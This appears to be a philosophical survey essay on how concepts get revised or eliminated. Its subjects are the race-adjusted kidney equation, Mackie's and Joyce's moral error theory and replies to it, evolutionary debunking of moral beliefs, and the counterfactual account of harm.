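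Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies filtered blood better on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Americans can usually start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

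In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. Its developers reported that its estimates were typically about 4 units too low for black patients and about 4 too high for others, while the old equation's were about 4 too high for black patients and nearly correct for others. Accuracy alone therefore did not decide the matter. Supporters of the change also argued that the old errors delayed treatment for black patients, and that doctors should not treat a social category as a fact about someone's kidneys. From 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to give black candidates credit for lost waiting time, and more than 14,000 had received it by early 2024.

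Race remains useful in some other medical settings. The philosopher Ian Hacking defends recruiting African American bone marrow donors specifically, because African American patients are more likely to find a match among them. Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, worries that using race in medicine makes old ideas of biological hierarchy respectable again.

The question has also become more political. In a March 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump criticised a Smithsonian exhibition for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. That June, the Behavior Genetics Association condemned the use of its field to support false claims about behavioural differences between social groups. According to its *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025), racial and ethnic groupings do not accurately map onto genetic differences. This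 is compatible with the cluster studies, which found an imperfect statistical match.

In April 2026 Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues published an analysis of ancient DNA from 15,836 people from West Eurasia. They reported that natural selection had changed the frequency of hundreds of genetic variants over the past ten thousand years, and that combinations of alleles that predict performance on cognitive tests today had become more common. The study tracked changes within West Eurasia and did not compare its people with other populations. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how supporters of race science now cite such work, and argues that by geneticists' own standards the evidence counts against race science.

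### What people dropped and what they kept

| Part of the older concept | What happened | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited essences | Scientists dropped it | No set of genes is common to all members of a race and absent in everyone else |
| Sharp boundaries | Scientists dropped it | Populations differ by degrees, and researchers choose how many groups to draw |
| Ranking | Most institutions reject it, but some people still believe it | Claims about natural ability lacked good evidence, and unequal moral worth was indefensible |
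| A link between appearance and ancestry | Kept, as a rough statistical pattern | It is often correct |
| Social groups and identities | Kept | They help explain how people live, and many people value them |

The concept of race seems to have been split more than eliminated. Geneticists now study ancestry and sociologists study racial groups, while the everyday word covers some of both. On the scale Ludwig uses to compare such cases, the belief in racial essences was a factual mistake, while continuing to call the remaining groups races was mostly a choice about classification.

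Genetic evidence was enough to refute the belief in racial essences, but it could not by itself refute the ranking of races. Edwards warns against basing moral equality on biological similarity, because any difference geneticists later found would then become an argument for inequality. An opponent of slavery in 1800 could reject the ranking without knowing about allele frequencies, because an enslaved person suffers as a slaveholder would, whatever their genes.

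People who wanted to change the concept of race relied on the concepts of harm and fairness. For example, critics of the old kidney equation said it harmed black patients and affected the waiting list unfairly.

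## Moral error theory

The critics of racial ranking assumed that some ways of treating people really are wrong. Moral error theorists deny this, because they think nothing is morally wrong. They can agree that slavery caused terrible suffering and want to abolish it, but they think it was not morally wrong. The theory gets its name from *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), by the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. Richard Joyce is its best-known recent defender.

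The argument has two steps:

- **Conceptual:** if an action is morally wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want.
- **Ontological:** nobody has reasons of that kind.

It follows that no action is morally wrong, but not that murder is morally acceptable. On the usual version of the theory, no action is morally right or acceptable either, just as a man without children is neither a strict father nor a lenient one.

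### Reasons that bind everyone

Some rules apply to people who do not care about them. Etiquette forbids even guests who have no wish to be polite from belching at the dinner table, but these guests may have no real reason to obey. *Metaethical Revisionism*, Prinzing's thesis on error theory, retells Joyce's example of Celadus, whom kidnappers force to fight as a gladiator. Celadus can survive only by throwing sand in his opponent's eyes, which the rules of combat forbid. He should throw the sand even though the rule applies to him.

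Most people do not seem to think of morality like this. If a killer says that he never accepted the rule against murder, we don't conclude that he had no reason to obey it. Mackie thought that philosophers from Plato to Kant, and ordinary people too, took moral requirements to bind everyone, whether or not they accept them. He imagined someone considering research on germ warfare, who may already know how he and his colleagues feel about the work but wants to know whether the work itself would be wrong. Mackie concluded that a claim to objectivity had become part of the ordinary meaning of moral words.

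Mackie rejected the idea of a standard with authority over people who have never accepted it. He did not object to evaluations based on a shared standard. The judges at a sheepdog trial, for example, can be right about which dog did best because they share a standard.

### Mackie's case against objective values

Mackie's argument from relativity starts from the differences between moral codes. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they discovered that monogamy is right. If there were objective values, most societies would have to perceive them very badly. Mackie found it simpler to suppose that moral codes reflect ways of life.

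Disagreement alone is weak evidence against objective moral values, since scientists disagree too. Mackie answered that scientific disputes usually come from inadequate evidence, which seems a poor explanation of disputes about monogamy. An opponent can reply that societies often apply the same general principle in different circumstances. Mackie thought this explained only part of the variation, because people often condemn a practice from an immediate reaction rather than a principle.

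Mackie's second argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning very strange. *The Argument from Queerness* explains that this is several arguments. One is that nothing else in the scientific picture of the world gives people reasons to act regardless of what they want. Another is that people would need a special faculty to detect objective values. He also asked how an action's wrongness could be connected to its other features. People say an act is wrong because it is cruel, but he could not see what this "because" referred to in the world.

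Some philosophers reply that reasons for belief are just as strange. The evidence gives a flat-earther a reason to believe the Earth is round, even if he would rather not. If reasons of this sort exist, binding reasons are not too strange to be real, and if they don't, nobody has a reason of this sort to believe error theory.

Railton rejects error theory, but his account of belief suggests a way to defend it. He separates whether a belief has good support, for example because a reliable method produced it, from whether a particular person has reason to hold it. The evidence could then support error theory without giving everyone a reason to believe it.

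Joyce defends the theory in other ways in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024). Jaquet (2025) discusses three of the book's arguments in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*. One is that moral facts require people to be morally responsible, and that nobody is. Jaquet replies that some moral facts do not require responsibility, and that some form of responsibility does exist.

### Translating "wrong"

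Joyce's comparison with tapu helps show what the conceptual step requires. Joyce says that if the Polynesians had allowed public nudity and forbidden burying the dead, but had no beliefs about pollution, the explorers could have translated "tapu" as "morally forbidden" and concluded that the islanders disagreed with them about which actions were forbidden. The belief in contagious pollution that the islanders actually held prevented this translation, so it was a non-negotiable part of the concept.

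A non-negotiable commitment may also be a combination of beliefs. Translators might accept "phlogiston" as the translation of a foreign word if its users rejected only one of the chemists' main beliefs about phlogiston, but not if its users rejected all of them. Joyce thinks this version of his test gives the same results as Lewis's near-enough rule.

We can apply the test to the concept of wrongness by imagining a people who use the word "schmong" to condemn murder and theft, and who teach their children not to do schmong things.

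| What these people deny | Would translators still use "wrong"? |
|---|---|
| Eating pork is schmong | Yes, because English speakers disagree about this too |
| A god forbids schmong actions | Yes, because atheists also call actions wrong |
| Anyone can justly complain about a schmong action | Probably not |
| People who care about nobody have a reason to avoid schmong actions | Philosophers disagree |

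Joyce would refuse the translation in the last case, because "schmong" would then resemble a term of etiquette. Railton's discussion of David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him, suggests the opposite answer. The knave can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust", then add "But what is that to me?" He distinguishes just institutions from those that only appear just, and he relies on the difference when he plans his crimes. He seems to understand justice without believing that it gives him a reason to act.

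Bloomfield (2013) argues in *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality* that ancient Greek moral philosophers began by asking how a person should live. Epicureans and Stoics gave different answers, but both relied on people's own wish to live well, so neither needed morality to have a mysterious authority. Bloomfield blames later thinkers, beginning with the medieval theologian Duns Scotus, for separating morality from self-interest. If the Greeks had theories of morality, the disputed commitment to such authority is not essential to morality. Joyce could answer that the Greeks were discussing virtue and happiness, and that our concept of a moral wrong came later.

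Surveys have not settled whether ordinary people assume that moral truths give everyone reasons to act. Prinzing found about a dozen studies of what ordinary people assume about morality, but nearly all of them tested a different assumption, that moral truths are the same for everyone. Joyce has conceded that the dispute is at a stalemate until someone gathers better evidence.

In his 2024 book, Joyce defends the conceptual step, the claim that moral talk aims to describe real moral facts, on the grounds that people who call stealing wrong without believing it are insincere. Sinclair (2025) objects to this argument in *Richard Joyce’s Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory*. One difficulty is that people who say a ship has moved without believing it are also insincere, even though motion is relative.

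### Finlay's mariner

Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, accepts that no reasons bind people regardless of what they want, but he rejects the conceptual step, the claim that such reasons are part of what moral words mean. Even a belief that everyone holds about something need not be part of what the word for it means. People who thought water was an element could still speak truly when they said there was water in a well.

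His other comparison is with motion. People once thought a thing either moves or stays still, without any need to say in relation to what. Finlay imagines an ancient mariner who sees one ship at anchor and another drifting, and says only the second has moved. On a modern view, both ships were also travelling round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. But the mariner's remark was true in relation to the surface of the Earth, even if he would have denied that motion is relative.

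Finlay thinks moral claims are relative in a similar way. To call an action wrong is to say that it conflicts with some standard or end, such as preventing suffering. Speakers rarely mention the end because their listeners usually share it, just as a rugby captain does not begin every instruction with "if you want to win". When listeners don't share the end, leaving it out is a way of demanding that they adopt it. This would explain why people condemn murderers who care nothing for morality.

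Joyce had already tried to explain why morality is unlike water and motion. He argued that the whole point of talking about witches was to refer to women with supernatural powers, so the concept could not survive the discovery that nobody has any. The point of talking about water was to refer to a substance with a common inner makeup, and people could still do that after discovering that water is a compound. They could also go on talking about motion almost as before after learning that it is relative. But Joyce thinks moral talk is more like talk of witches, because its whole point is to say that actions are wrong regardless of anyone's desires or culture.

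Finlay replies that Joyce also recommends keeping moral talk as a useful fiction, so it must have some purpose that survives the error. Joyce can answer that the only purpose that matters here is referring to something. Finlay therefore looks at how people decide when to use the words "witch" and "wrong". A villager might suspect a woman of witchcraft because her enemies fall ill, but he can imagine a witch whose enemies stay healthy, so the illness is only evidence of witchcraft. Finlay thinks that an action's wrongness, by contrast, consists in its conflict with our ends.

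In a published response, Joyce objected that people judge actions by evidence such as suffering and selfish intentions, much as witch-hunters relied on confessions and suspicious behaviour. Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, answers that this evidence is too varied to explain moral judgements on its own. For example, hurting someone looks quite different from signing an order that authorises torture, but the two are connected by their bearing on an end people care about, the prevention of suffering.

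Joyce also imagined a judge at the Nuremberg trials who told the Nazis that their actions were wrong "according to our standards". Joyce thought this would have said too little. Finlay agrees, because mentioning the standard weakens the demand that the Nazis respect it. He adds that their actions were wrong in relation to general human wellbeing, regardless of anyone's standards.

This answer is only partly satisfying. A Nazi could say that the same actions were right in relation to the power of the German state, and Finlay's account offers no further fact that makes human wellbeing the correct end. The mariner's case is easier because everyone on board would naturally judge motion by the same surroundings. Finlay accepts that some moral claims may assume more authority than anything has, perhaps especially in confrontations like this one. But error theory is correct only if every claim that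 an action is wrong is untrue, and the mariner example gives good reason to doubt that.

### Lewis on values

Lewis took a position between Mackie and his opponents. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when people imagine as fully and vividly as possible what having the thing would be like.

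"We" refers to the speaker and people like the speaker, so creatures with a very different psychology might have different values. Lewis therefore concedes that, strictly speaking, Mackie is right. A genuine value would be something that anyone who fully understood it must value, whatever that person was like, and nothing meets this condition. But loosely speaking, values exist, because the things that people like us would value come close enough to deserve the name.

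Lewis applied the same near-enough rule to dephlogisticated air. He thought philosophers could either announce the result as a disaster or say calmly that values are not quite what some people supposed, and he preferred the second. On his view, Joyce and Railton might agree completely about what the world is like and differ only about how strictly to use moral words.

### Water, polywater and Moral Twin Earth

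Railton rejects error theory and instead identifies moral properties with natural ones, as chemists identified water with H₂O. If this works, it also answers Mackie's question about what "because" means in "it is wrong because it is cruel". By Railton's definition of rightness, cruelty is wrong because people who gave its victims' interests equal weight would not rationally approve of it, so no mysterious further connection between cruelty and wrongness is needed.

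But explaining something can also eliminate it. Railton's example is polywater. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a new form of water, condensed in very thin glass or quartz tubes. It was thicker than ordinary water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. Other chemists later found that the samples were ordinary water with impurities, and one of them showed that sweat had a similar infrared spectrum. This explained the observations but gave the chemists no reason to say that polywater was real. By contrast, the discovery that water is H₂O vindicated belief in water, because H₂O does most of what people thought water did.

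For morality to be vindicated, some natural property would likewise have to have most of the features people expect of wrongness. Joyce holds that no natural property has the necessary authority, which would mean that wrongness, like polywater, does not exist. On Railton's view, a natural property fits well enough for wrongness to be real, as water is.

Richard Boyd developed another version of the comparison in 1988. He argued that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, physical health and control over one's own life, and that these form a single kind because they tend to support one another. Someone with friends may recover better from an illness, for example, and a healthy person can more easily keep up friendships. Boyd also held a causal theory of reference, so he thought "good" could refer to the cluster despite speakers' false beliefs, provided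 that the cluster guides what they say over time.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth. Suppose people's use of "wrong" on Earth depends on how actions affect wellbeing, whereas on Moral Twin Earth it depends on whether actions break certain rules. People on both planets use the word to criticise one another and decide what to do. A doctor from Earth says it would not be wrong to kill one patient to save five, and a doctor from Moral Twin Earth says it would.

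If Boyd is right, "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets, so the doctors are talking about different things and don't disagree, just as a visitor from Earth has no dispute with the locals after learning that their "water" is XYZ. But the doctors plainly seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that "wrong" does not refer in the way "water" does.

David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell replied in 2013 that people can disagree even when they use a word with different meanings. Two sports fans might argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete, although one of them applies "athlete" only to humans. They agree about everything the horse did, but they have a real dispute about how to use the word, which could affect who goes on a list of great athletes. The doctors could likewise be disagreeing about what to do, or about which concept of wrongness to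 use when deciding.

The contrast with water may also be weaker than Horgan and Timmons assumed, since most people Tobia and colleagues surveyed did not simply deny that a liquid like XYZ is water. But neither reply shows which doctor is right. The comparison with water could therefore support the claim that moral properties exist without giving people a way to settle their deepest moral disagreements.

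### What error theorists propose to do next

Error theorists disagree about what people should do if the theory is true.

| Proposal | Would people still say "stealing is wrong"? | Would they believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk | No | No |
| Treat it as a useful fiction | Yes | No |
| Keep it | Yes | Yes, except when thinking about philosophy |
| Replace it | Yes, with a revised meaning | Yes, in the revised sense |

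Abolitionists want to drop moral talk, as doctors dropped talk of the four bodily humours. They argue that it does more harm than good, for example by helping governments to justify wars. Morris (2025), in a review of Joyce's *Morality*, takes this possibility seriously and cites a study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Eight of the ten countries where people put least emphasis on morality had less favourable attitudes to violence than average, while seven of the ten where people put most emphasis on it had more favourable attitudes. These figures do not show that morality causes violence, because people in violent places might have more reason to talk about right and wrong.

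Joyce prefers fictionalism. He compares it to being absorbed in a film and feeling real fear without believing that the monster exists. Someone who treats stealing as simply forbidden does not have to weigh each opportunity to steal, and may resist temptations that would do long-term damage. Morris doubts that a fiction can do this, because people who know they adopted a rule only because it is useful may abandon it when temptation is strongest.

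Others, including the philosopher Jonas Olson, would keep ordinary moral beliefs and set error theory aside except in philosophical discussion. This avoids the problem of motivation, but it requires people to hold beliefs that they reject when they think carefully.

Prinzing recommends replacing the faulty parts of moral concepts. He describes Ivan, who believes that morality consists of God's commands and then loses his faith. At first Ivan thinks that nothing is right or wrong, but later he decides that his mistake was to think that morality depended on God. Prinzing argues that people who give up the belief in binding reasons could revise their concepts in the same way. He admits that some revisions only change the subject. For example, someone who used "God" for a being that did not create the universe would no longer be talking about the God of the Bible.

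Mackie may have favoured a revision too. After rejecting objective values in the first chapter of his book, he discussed which moral principles people should adopt. Gilbert Harman joked that this was almost like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) argues that Mackie was consistent. Berker counts 46 places in the chapter where Mackie says there are no objective values, and none where he says there are no moral values. On this reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist but that people create them.

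Prinzing more cautiously reads Mackie as thinking that present moral claims were false but that people could repair the concepts. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie’s Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, still takes him to deny that moral properties exist. If either Berker or Prinzing is right, Mackie, unlike Joyce, did not regard the disputed commitment as non-negotiable.

Accepting error theory therefore does not settle whether moral concepts will stay in use. Only abolition would count as full elimination. Whether to abolish moral concepts depends largely on what moral talk does for people, which is a separate question from whether any of it is true.

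### Wrong and harm

Even if error theory is correct about wrongness, it may not apply to harm. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking damages the lungs, and so harms him, can be right even if the patient does not care. Joyce's test gives a similar result. If a people had a word for what burns, poison and broken legs do to someone, but denied that everyone has a reason to avoid causing these things, translators would readily translate it as "harm", since a soldier can say in English that he means to harm the enemy without admitting any reason to stop. An error theorist can therefore say that slavery harmed the people it enslaved.

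Some judgements about harm may nevertheless carry a commitment like the one Mackie rejected. Suppose a man lives alone, wants no friends and never regrets it. Someone who says that his solitude harms him may mean that he has a reason to seek company even if he doesn't want it. If so, error theorists could object to this claim as they do to claims about wrongness, but their objection would not affect the claim about broken legs.

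## Evolutionary debunking of moral beliefs

According to a debunking argument, a belief is unjustified because its causes have no suitable link to its truth. Error theorists argue that moral beliefs are untrue, whereas critics who use debunking arguments can leave that question open. Most recent debunking arguments about morality appeal to natural selection. Some also apply to the belief that a broken leg is bad for the person who has it, a belief that error theory about wrongness does not challenge.

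### Explaining moral observations

Educated Europeans stopped believing in witches partly because they came to expect that illness had other explanations. Gilbert Harman asked whether we can do without moral facts in the same way. In *Ethics and observation*, he imagines someone who turns a corner and sees a group of youths set fire to a cat. The onlooker just sees that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman asks whether this reaction is due to the actual wrongness of the act or only to the onlooker's moral upbringing.

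Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain Harman's comparison with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has passed. Harman holds that an observation supports a theory only if the theory's truth is part of the best explanation of why the observation was made. The physicist relies on background beliefs too, but the best explanation of the observation also includes a real proton. The onlooker's moral beliefs, however, seem enough to explain the reaction to the burning cat. So, on his view, the onlooker lacks the kind of evidence for wrongness that the physicist has for protons.

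Nicholas Sturgeon replied that wrongness does affect what people believe. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains, he thinks what the youths did to the cat is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If they had not been doing wrong, they would not have been acting cruelly. They might have been stroking the cat, for example, and the onlooker would not have thought that wrong. Sturgeon also thinks moral facts help explain history, and he argues that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved. Harman could answer that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did without any moral facts.

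A witch-hunter could also pass Sturgeon's test. Suppose he thinks that muttering curses makes a woman a witch. He can then say that if she had not been a witch, she would not have muttered curses, and her neighbours would not have suspected her. The test therefore helps only if cruelty really makes actions wrong. Sturgeon thinks we may assume this, just as physicists assume a theory of protons to interpret a vapour trail. Harman's supporters can reply that physicists' theories have passed other tests.

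### The argument from natural selection

Harman's challenge does not depend on where moral beliefs first came from. Evolutionary debunkers add an account of their origin:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced people's moral judgements.
2. It would have favoured the same judgements whether or not they were true.
3. If the causes of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and nothing else supports it, the belief is unjustified.
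4. Nothing else supports our moral beliefs.
5. So our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Joyce supports the third step with an example in his 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes people to believe this. Unless you find other evidence about the battle, you should no longer be confident that he lost. Joyce thinks an even closer comparison would be a pill that made people believe in Napoleon at all, because in his view natural selection gave people moral concepts themselves.

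According to Adams's (2007) *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce thinks moral concepts were useful because they strengthened people's motivation and helped them coordinate. Someone who regards cheating as forbidden may resist it more reliably than someone who only expects to regret it. The belief can have this benefit even if nothing is actually forbidden.

### Parental care, fairness and harm

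Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, supports the first step by asking why certain judgements are so common. People nearly everywhere think they have special duties to their own children and should return favours. They could have thought they owed more to strangers' children, or that a favour was a reason to harm whoever did it. Creatures that felt this way would have left few descendants. Street also notes that chimpanzees seem inclined to protect their young and to help those who have groomed them.

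Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies in people, such as a feeling that a crying infant calls for help, and that culture and reflection then turned these into full moral judgements. If we had evolved like lions, males might have felt that killing other males' offspring was called for, and our morality would probably have been very different.

Biologists can explain some of these tendencies better than others. By W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

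rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. Suppose a helper gives up one expected offspring so that a relative can have three more. For a parent and child, r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5 and the gene spreads. For first cousins r is 1/8, so rb is only 0.375 and it does not.

Helping someone unrelated can also benefit the helper if the recipient returns the favour. With the same loss to the helper and gain to the recipient, the chance of an equal return has to be more than one in three. This explains why people return favours to neighbours, but not why they think it unfair to cheat a tourist they will never see again.

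| Common judgement | Proposed explanation | What remains to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Parents should look after their own children | Children carry their parents' genes | Why people admire those who adopt |
| People should return favours | Helpers gain when others repay them | Why fairness extends to people who cannot repay |
| People who deliberately harm others deserve punishment | Shunning or punishing attackers prevents further harm | Why it is wrong to harm outsiders when this would be profitable |

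Evolutionary biologists have proposed answers to the questions in the last column. The evidence is strongest for parental care, which is widespread among animals that make no moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* says that adaptation is often the best explanation of parental care and cooperation, but treats it as a separate question whether the human capacity to be guided by norms is an adaptation. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the specific hypotheses Street and Joyce rely on.

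Debunkers can accept that evolution doesn't explain some moral beliefs, because other causes of a belief can also be unconnected with its truth. For example, if people learned to treat strangers fairly because trading societies grew rich, a debunker can question whether wealth has any connection with moral truth. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, concludes that the strongest empirical argument against moral realism should draw on history as well as evolution.

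### Street's dilemma

*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) defines moral realism as including the claims that some moral judgements are true and that their truth does not depend on minds or language. Street argues against a broader form of realism, which holds that some truths about value, including truths about what people have reason to do, are independent of all our attitudes. She asks its defenders how these truths are related to the evolutionary causes of our judgements.

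If selection's influence on people's value judgements has no relation to the truth about value, trusting those judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. People might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may say that careful reflection corrects the errors. Street answers that people can only test some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted the whole set, it also distorted the ones they use for testing.

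Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect truths about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. An animal that notices a fire can avoid being burned, but it is unclear how noticing an independent moral truth would have helped. It is simpler to say that ancestors who felt they should look after their children did so and therefore left more descendants. The same kind of explanation also covers the widespread tendency to favour one's own group. Many people now reject that tendency, so a realist can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors detected the truth.

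Realists who identify value with natural facts have a better answer, since natural facts can affect whether people survive. If being harmed is the same thing as being injured, for example, it is clear why our ancestors learned to notice harm. Street replies that people still use value judgements to decide which natural facts matter, and these judgements have the same evolutionary history. Her objection does not apply to Railton's account of a person's own good, because on that account a person's good depends on what they would want to want if fully informed.

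### Perception and mathematics

Natural selection also shaped our eyes, but this does not undermine our belief that there is a cliff ahead. That belief helps us survive because the cliff is there, so the second step of the debunking argument fails for it.

This defence relies on scientific knowledge that people gained through their senses. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception. If we must give up every belief that we cannot support independently, we lose our beliefs about cliffs and about evolution. She thinks debunkers should use a weaker rule, under which we must give up a belief when we have good reason to think it is mistaken.

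*Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova, 2014) compares a sceptic, who merely points out that your senses might deceive you, with an optometrist whose tests suggest you are colour-blind. The optometrist gives you a specific reason to doubt your judgements about colour. A debunker who wants to challenge only moral beliefs needs evidence of this kind.

Joyce thinks mathematical beliefs are safe from debunking because their usefulness depends on their truth. If two lions enter a cave and one leaves, someone who thinks that two minus one is zero may walk in and die. But the danger comes from the remaining lion, whose presence we can describe without mentioning numbers. Justin Clarke-Doane uses this kind of point to argue that realists about mathematics face much the same challenge as moral realists. If he is right, debunkers must either accept doubts about mathematics or explain why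 moral beliefs are more vulnerable.

Debunkers also need to exempt beliefs about evidence. People presumably evolved to treat the fact that every known tiger eats meat as a reason to expect that the next one will. Street thinks her argument extends to such reasons for belief. Vavova objects that a debunker who tells us to distrust our judgements about reasons for belief cannot then give us a reason to believe the debunking argument.

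### Third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs match independent truths about value. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes two usual explanations for such a match: one set of facts causes the other, or one consists of the other. Enoch instead uses a third factor connected to both, as when two clocks agree because the same person set them.

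Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is generally good. Natural selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, so people ended up with beliefs that are at least roughly in line with what is good, even though their ancestors did not detect goodness. People can then correct and extend these beliefs by reasoning.

Street said that realists who accept any relation between selection and moral truth must claim that selection favoured the ability to detect that truth. According to course notes from Harvard University, this argument has a gap, since selection could have made moral beliefs match the truth without favouring them for being true, as Enoch suggests.

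Vavova objects that Enoch assumes a value judgement of the kind in dispute. A witch-hunter could likewise say that suspicion is a good guide to witchcraft because envy both leads women to bewitch their neighbours and makes the neighbours suspicious. This would explain why suspicions were accurate if envious women did bewitch people, but it gives no reason to believe that they did. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, also rejects third-factor replies, arguing that moral realists do not meet the conditions under which such replies would work.

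Vavova suggests that realists could start from the less controversial assumption that pain is bad. Street had already argued that this will not help. Some patients report that after taking a drug they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why it must be bad for them. If it is no longer pain, a feeling counts as pain only when the person feeling it dislikes it, and its badness depends partly on that attitude. A realist can accept the second answer and still say that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. This seems reasonable, though it gives up the strict version of realism that Street argues against.

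Vavova also objects that debunkers must know something about moral truth to show that natural selection led us away from it. We think that adaptive beliefs and true ones differ partly because we judge, for example, that racism is wrong even if suspicion of outsiders once helped people to survive. If debunkers may rely on such judgements, Enoch may rely on the judgement that survival is good. But if nobody may rely on moral judgements, we cannot tell whether selection led us towards the truth or away from it.

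Debunkers can answer that they only need to show that a match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth would be a coincidence. Vavova thinks this turns their argument back into general scepticism, since any coherent set of beliefs might be wrong. Her objection is strong against debunking all moral beliefs at once, but it doesn't rule out debunking narrower sets of beliefs. In one experiment, employers preferred applicants with typically white names to those with typically black names, although the CVs were otherwise identical. An employer who learns this has good reason to distrust a first impression, because they can still check it against their other beliefs about what makes a good employee.

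### Unjustified beliefs and empty concepts

Showing that a belief is unjustified does not show that it is false, still less that its concepts apply to nothing. In Joyce's example, a person who learns that a pill caused their belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo should stop being confident in it, even though Napoleon did lose. In his 2006 book, Joyce therefore concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified. His claim that they are untrue rests on a separate argument about binding reasons.

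Michael Ruse goes further and calls objective morality an illusion that helps people cooperate. He compares it with the messages that grieving families thought they received from dead soldiers through spiritualist mediums. Once we understand how grief led people to believe in these messages, we don't need to suppose that the dead were speaking.

This comparison relies on the principle that we should not believe in things that explain nothing. The principle works well against spirits and witches, because people used them to explain messages and illnesses. It is less clearly relevant to fairness, since people call a wage unfair mainly to criticise it, not to explain anything.

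Street also denies that there are values independent of everyone's attitudes, but keeps the concept of value. On her view, breaking a bone is bad because people judge it to be bad and this judgement survives scrutiny in light of their other attitudes. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is still mistaken if that belief would not survive the same scrutiny. But a person who coherently valued cruelty above everything else would not be mistaken, which many people will find as hard to accept as the similar consequence of Finlay's view.

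To conclude that nothing is good, bad, fair or harmful, a debunker therefore needs two further premises:

- No values exist independently of people's attitudes.
- Such independence is a non-negotiable commitment of value concepts.

Street accepts the first premise and rejects the second. The second is a claim about what people mean, so no discovery about natural selection could establish it on its own. Even if both premises are true, the concepts will be eliminated only if people also stop applying them. Ruse does not expect this, because he thinks the tendencies that natural selection gave us are too strong for a philosophical argument to remove.

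## Harm and wellbeing

Error theorists and debunkers question moral judgements in general, while the philosopher Ben Bradley objects to the concept of harm in particular. In 2012 he argued that every definition of harm fails and that the concept deserves to "go the way of phlogiston", a phrase that Johansson and Risberg quote in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. Most of the definitions he rejected explain harm by its effect on wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, so doubts about the concept of wellbeing are also doubts about harm.

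### The counterfactual account

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off, on the whole, without it. Because the comparison is made on the whole, a painful operation that saves a life can count as a benefit.

Suppose X shoots Z dead, but Y would have killed Z a moment later if X had not. The account implies that X did Z almost no harm. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) discusses a version in which X and Y fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed Z. In that case, the account implies that neither shot harmed Z.

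Bradley's own example shows the opposite problem. As Nathan Hanna retells it in *Harm*, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

In *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, Feit (2017) accepts that Batman harmed Robin and tries to explain why people think otherwise. According to the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, Feit also argues that we have only weak reasons not to harm people as such. Those reasons become strong when the people harmed have a legitimate interest in what we do, and Robin presumably has no such interest in what Batman does with his golf clubs. This defence keeps the definition, but it means we can't infer "you need a very good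 reason to do it" from "that would harm her", as people usually do.

To deal with the two killers, Feit says that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone, as several pearls can form a circle. On the simplest version of this idea, a group of events harms Z if

1. Z would have been better off if none of them had happened, and
2. no smaller group within it meets the first condition.

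The two simultaneous shots pass this test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. But the account still doesn't imply that X's shot harmed Z, though most people would think it obvious that it did. If Y only waits round the corner, ready to shoot, a defender of the account has to say that X's shot and Y's readiness together harmed Z, although Y did nothing to Z.

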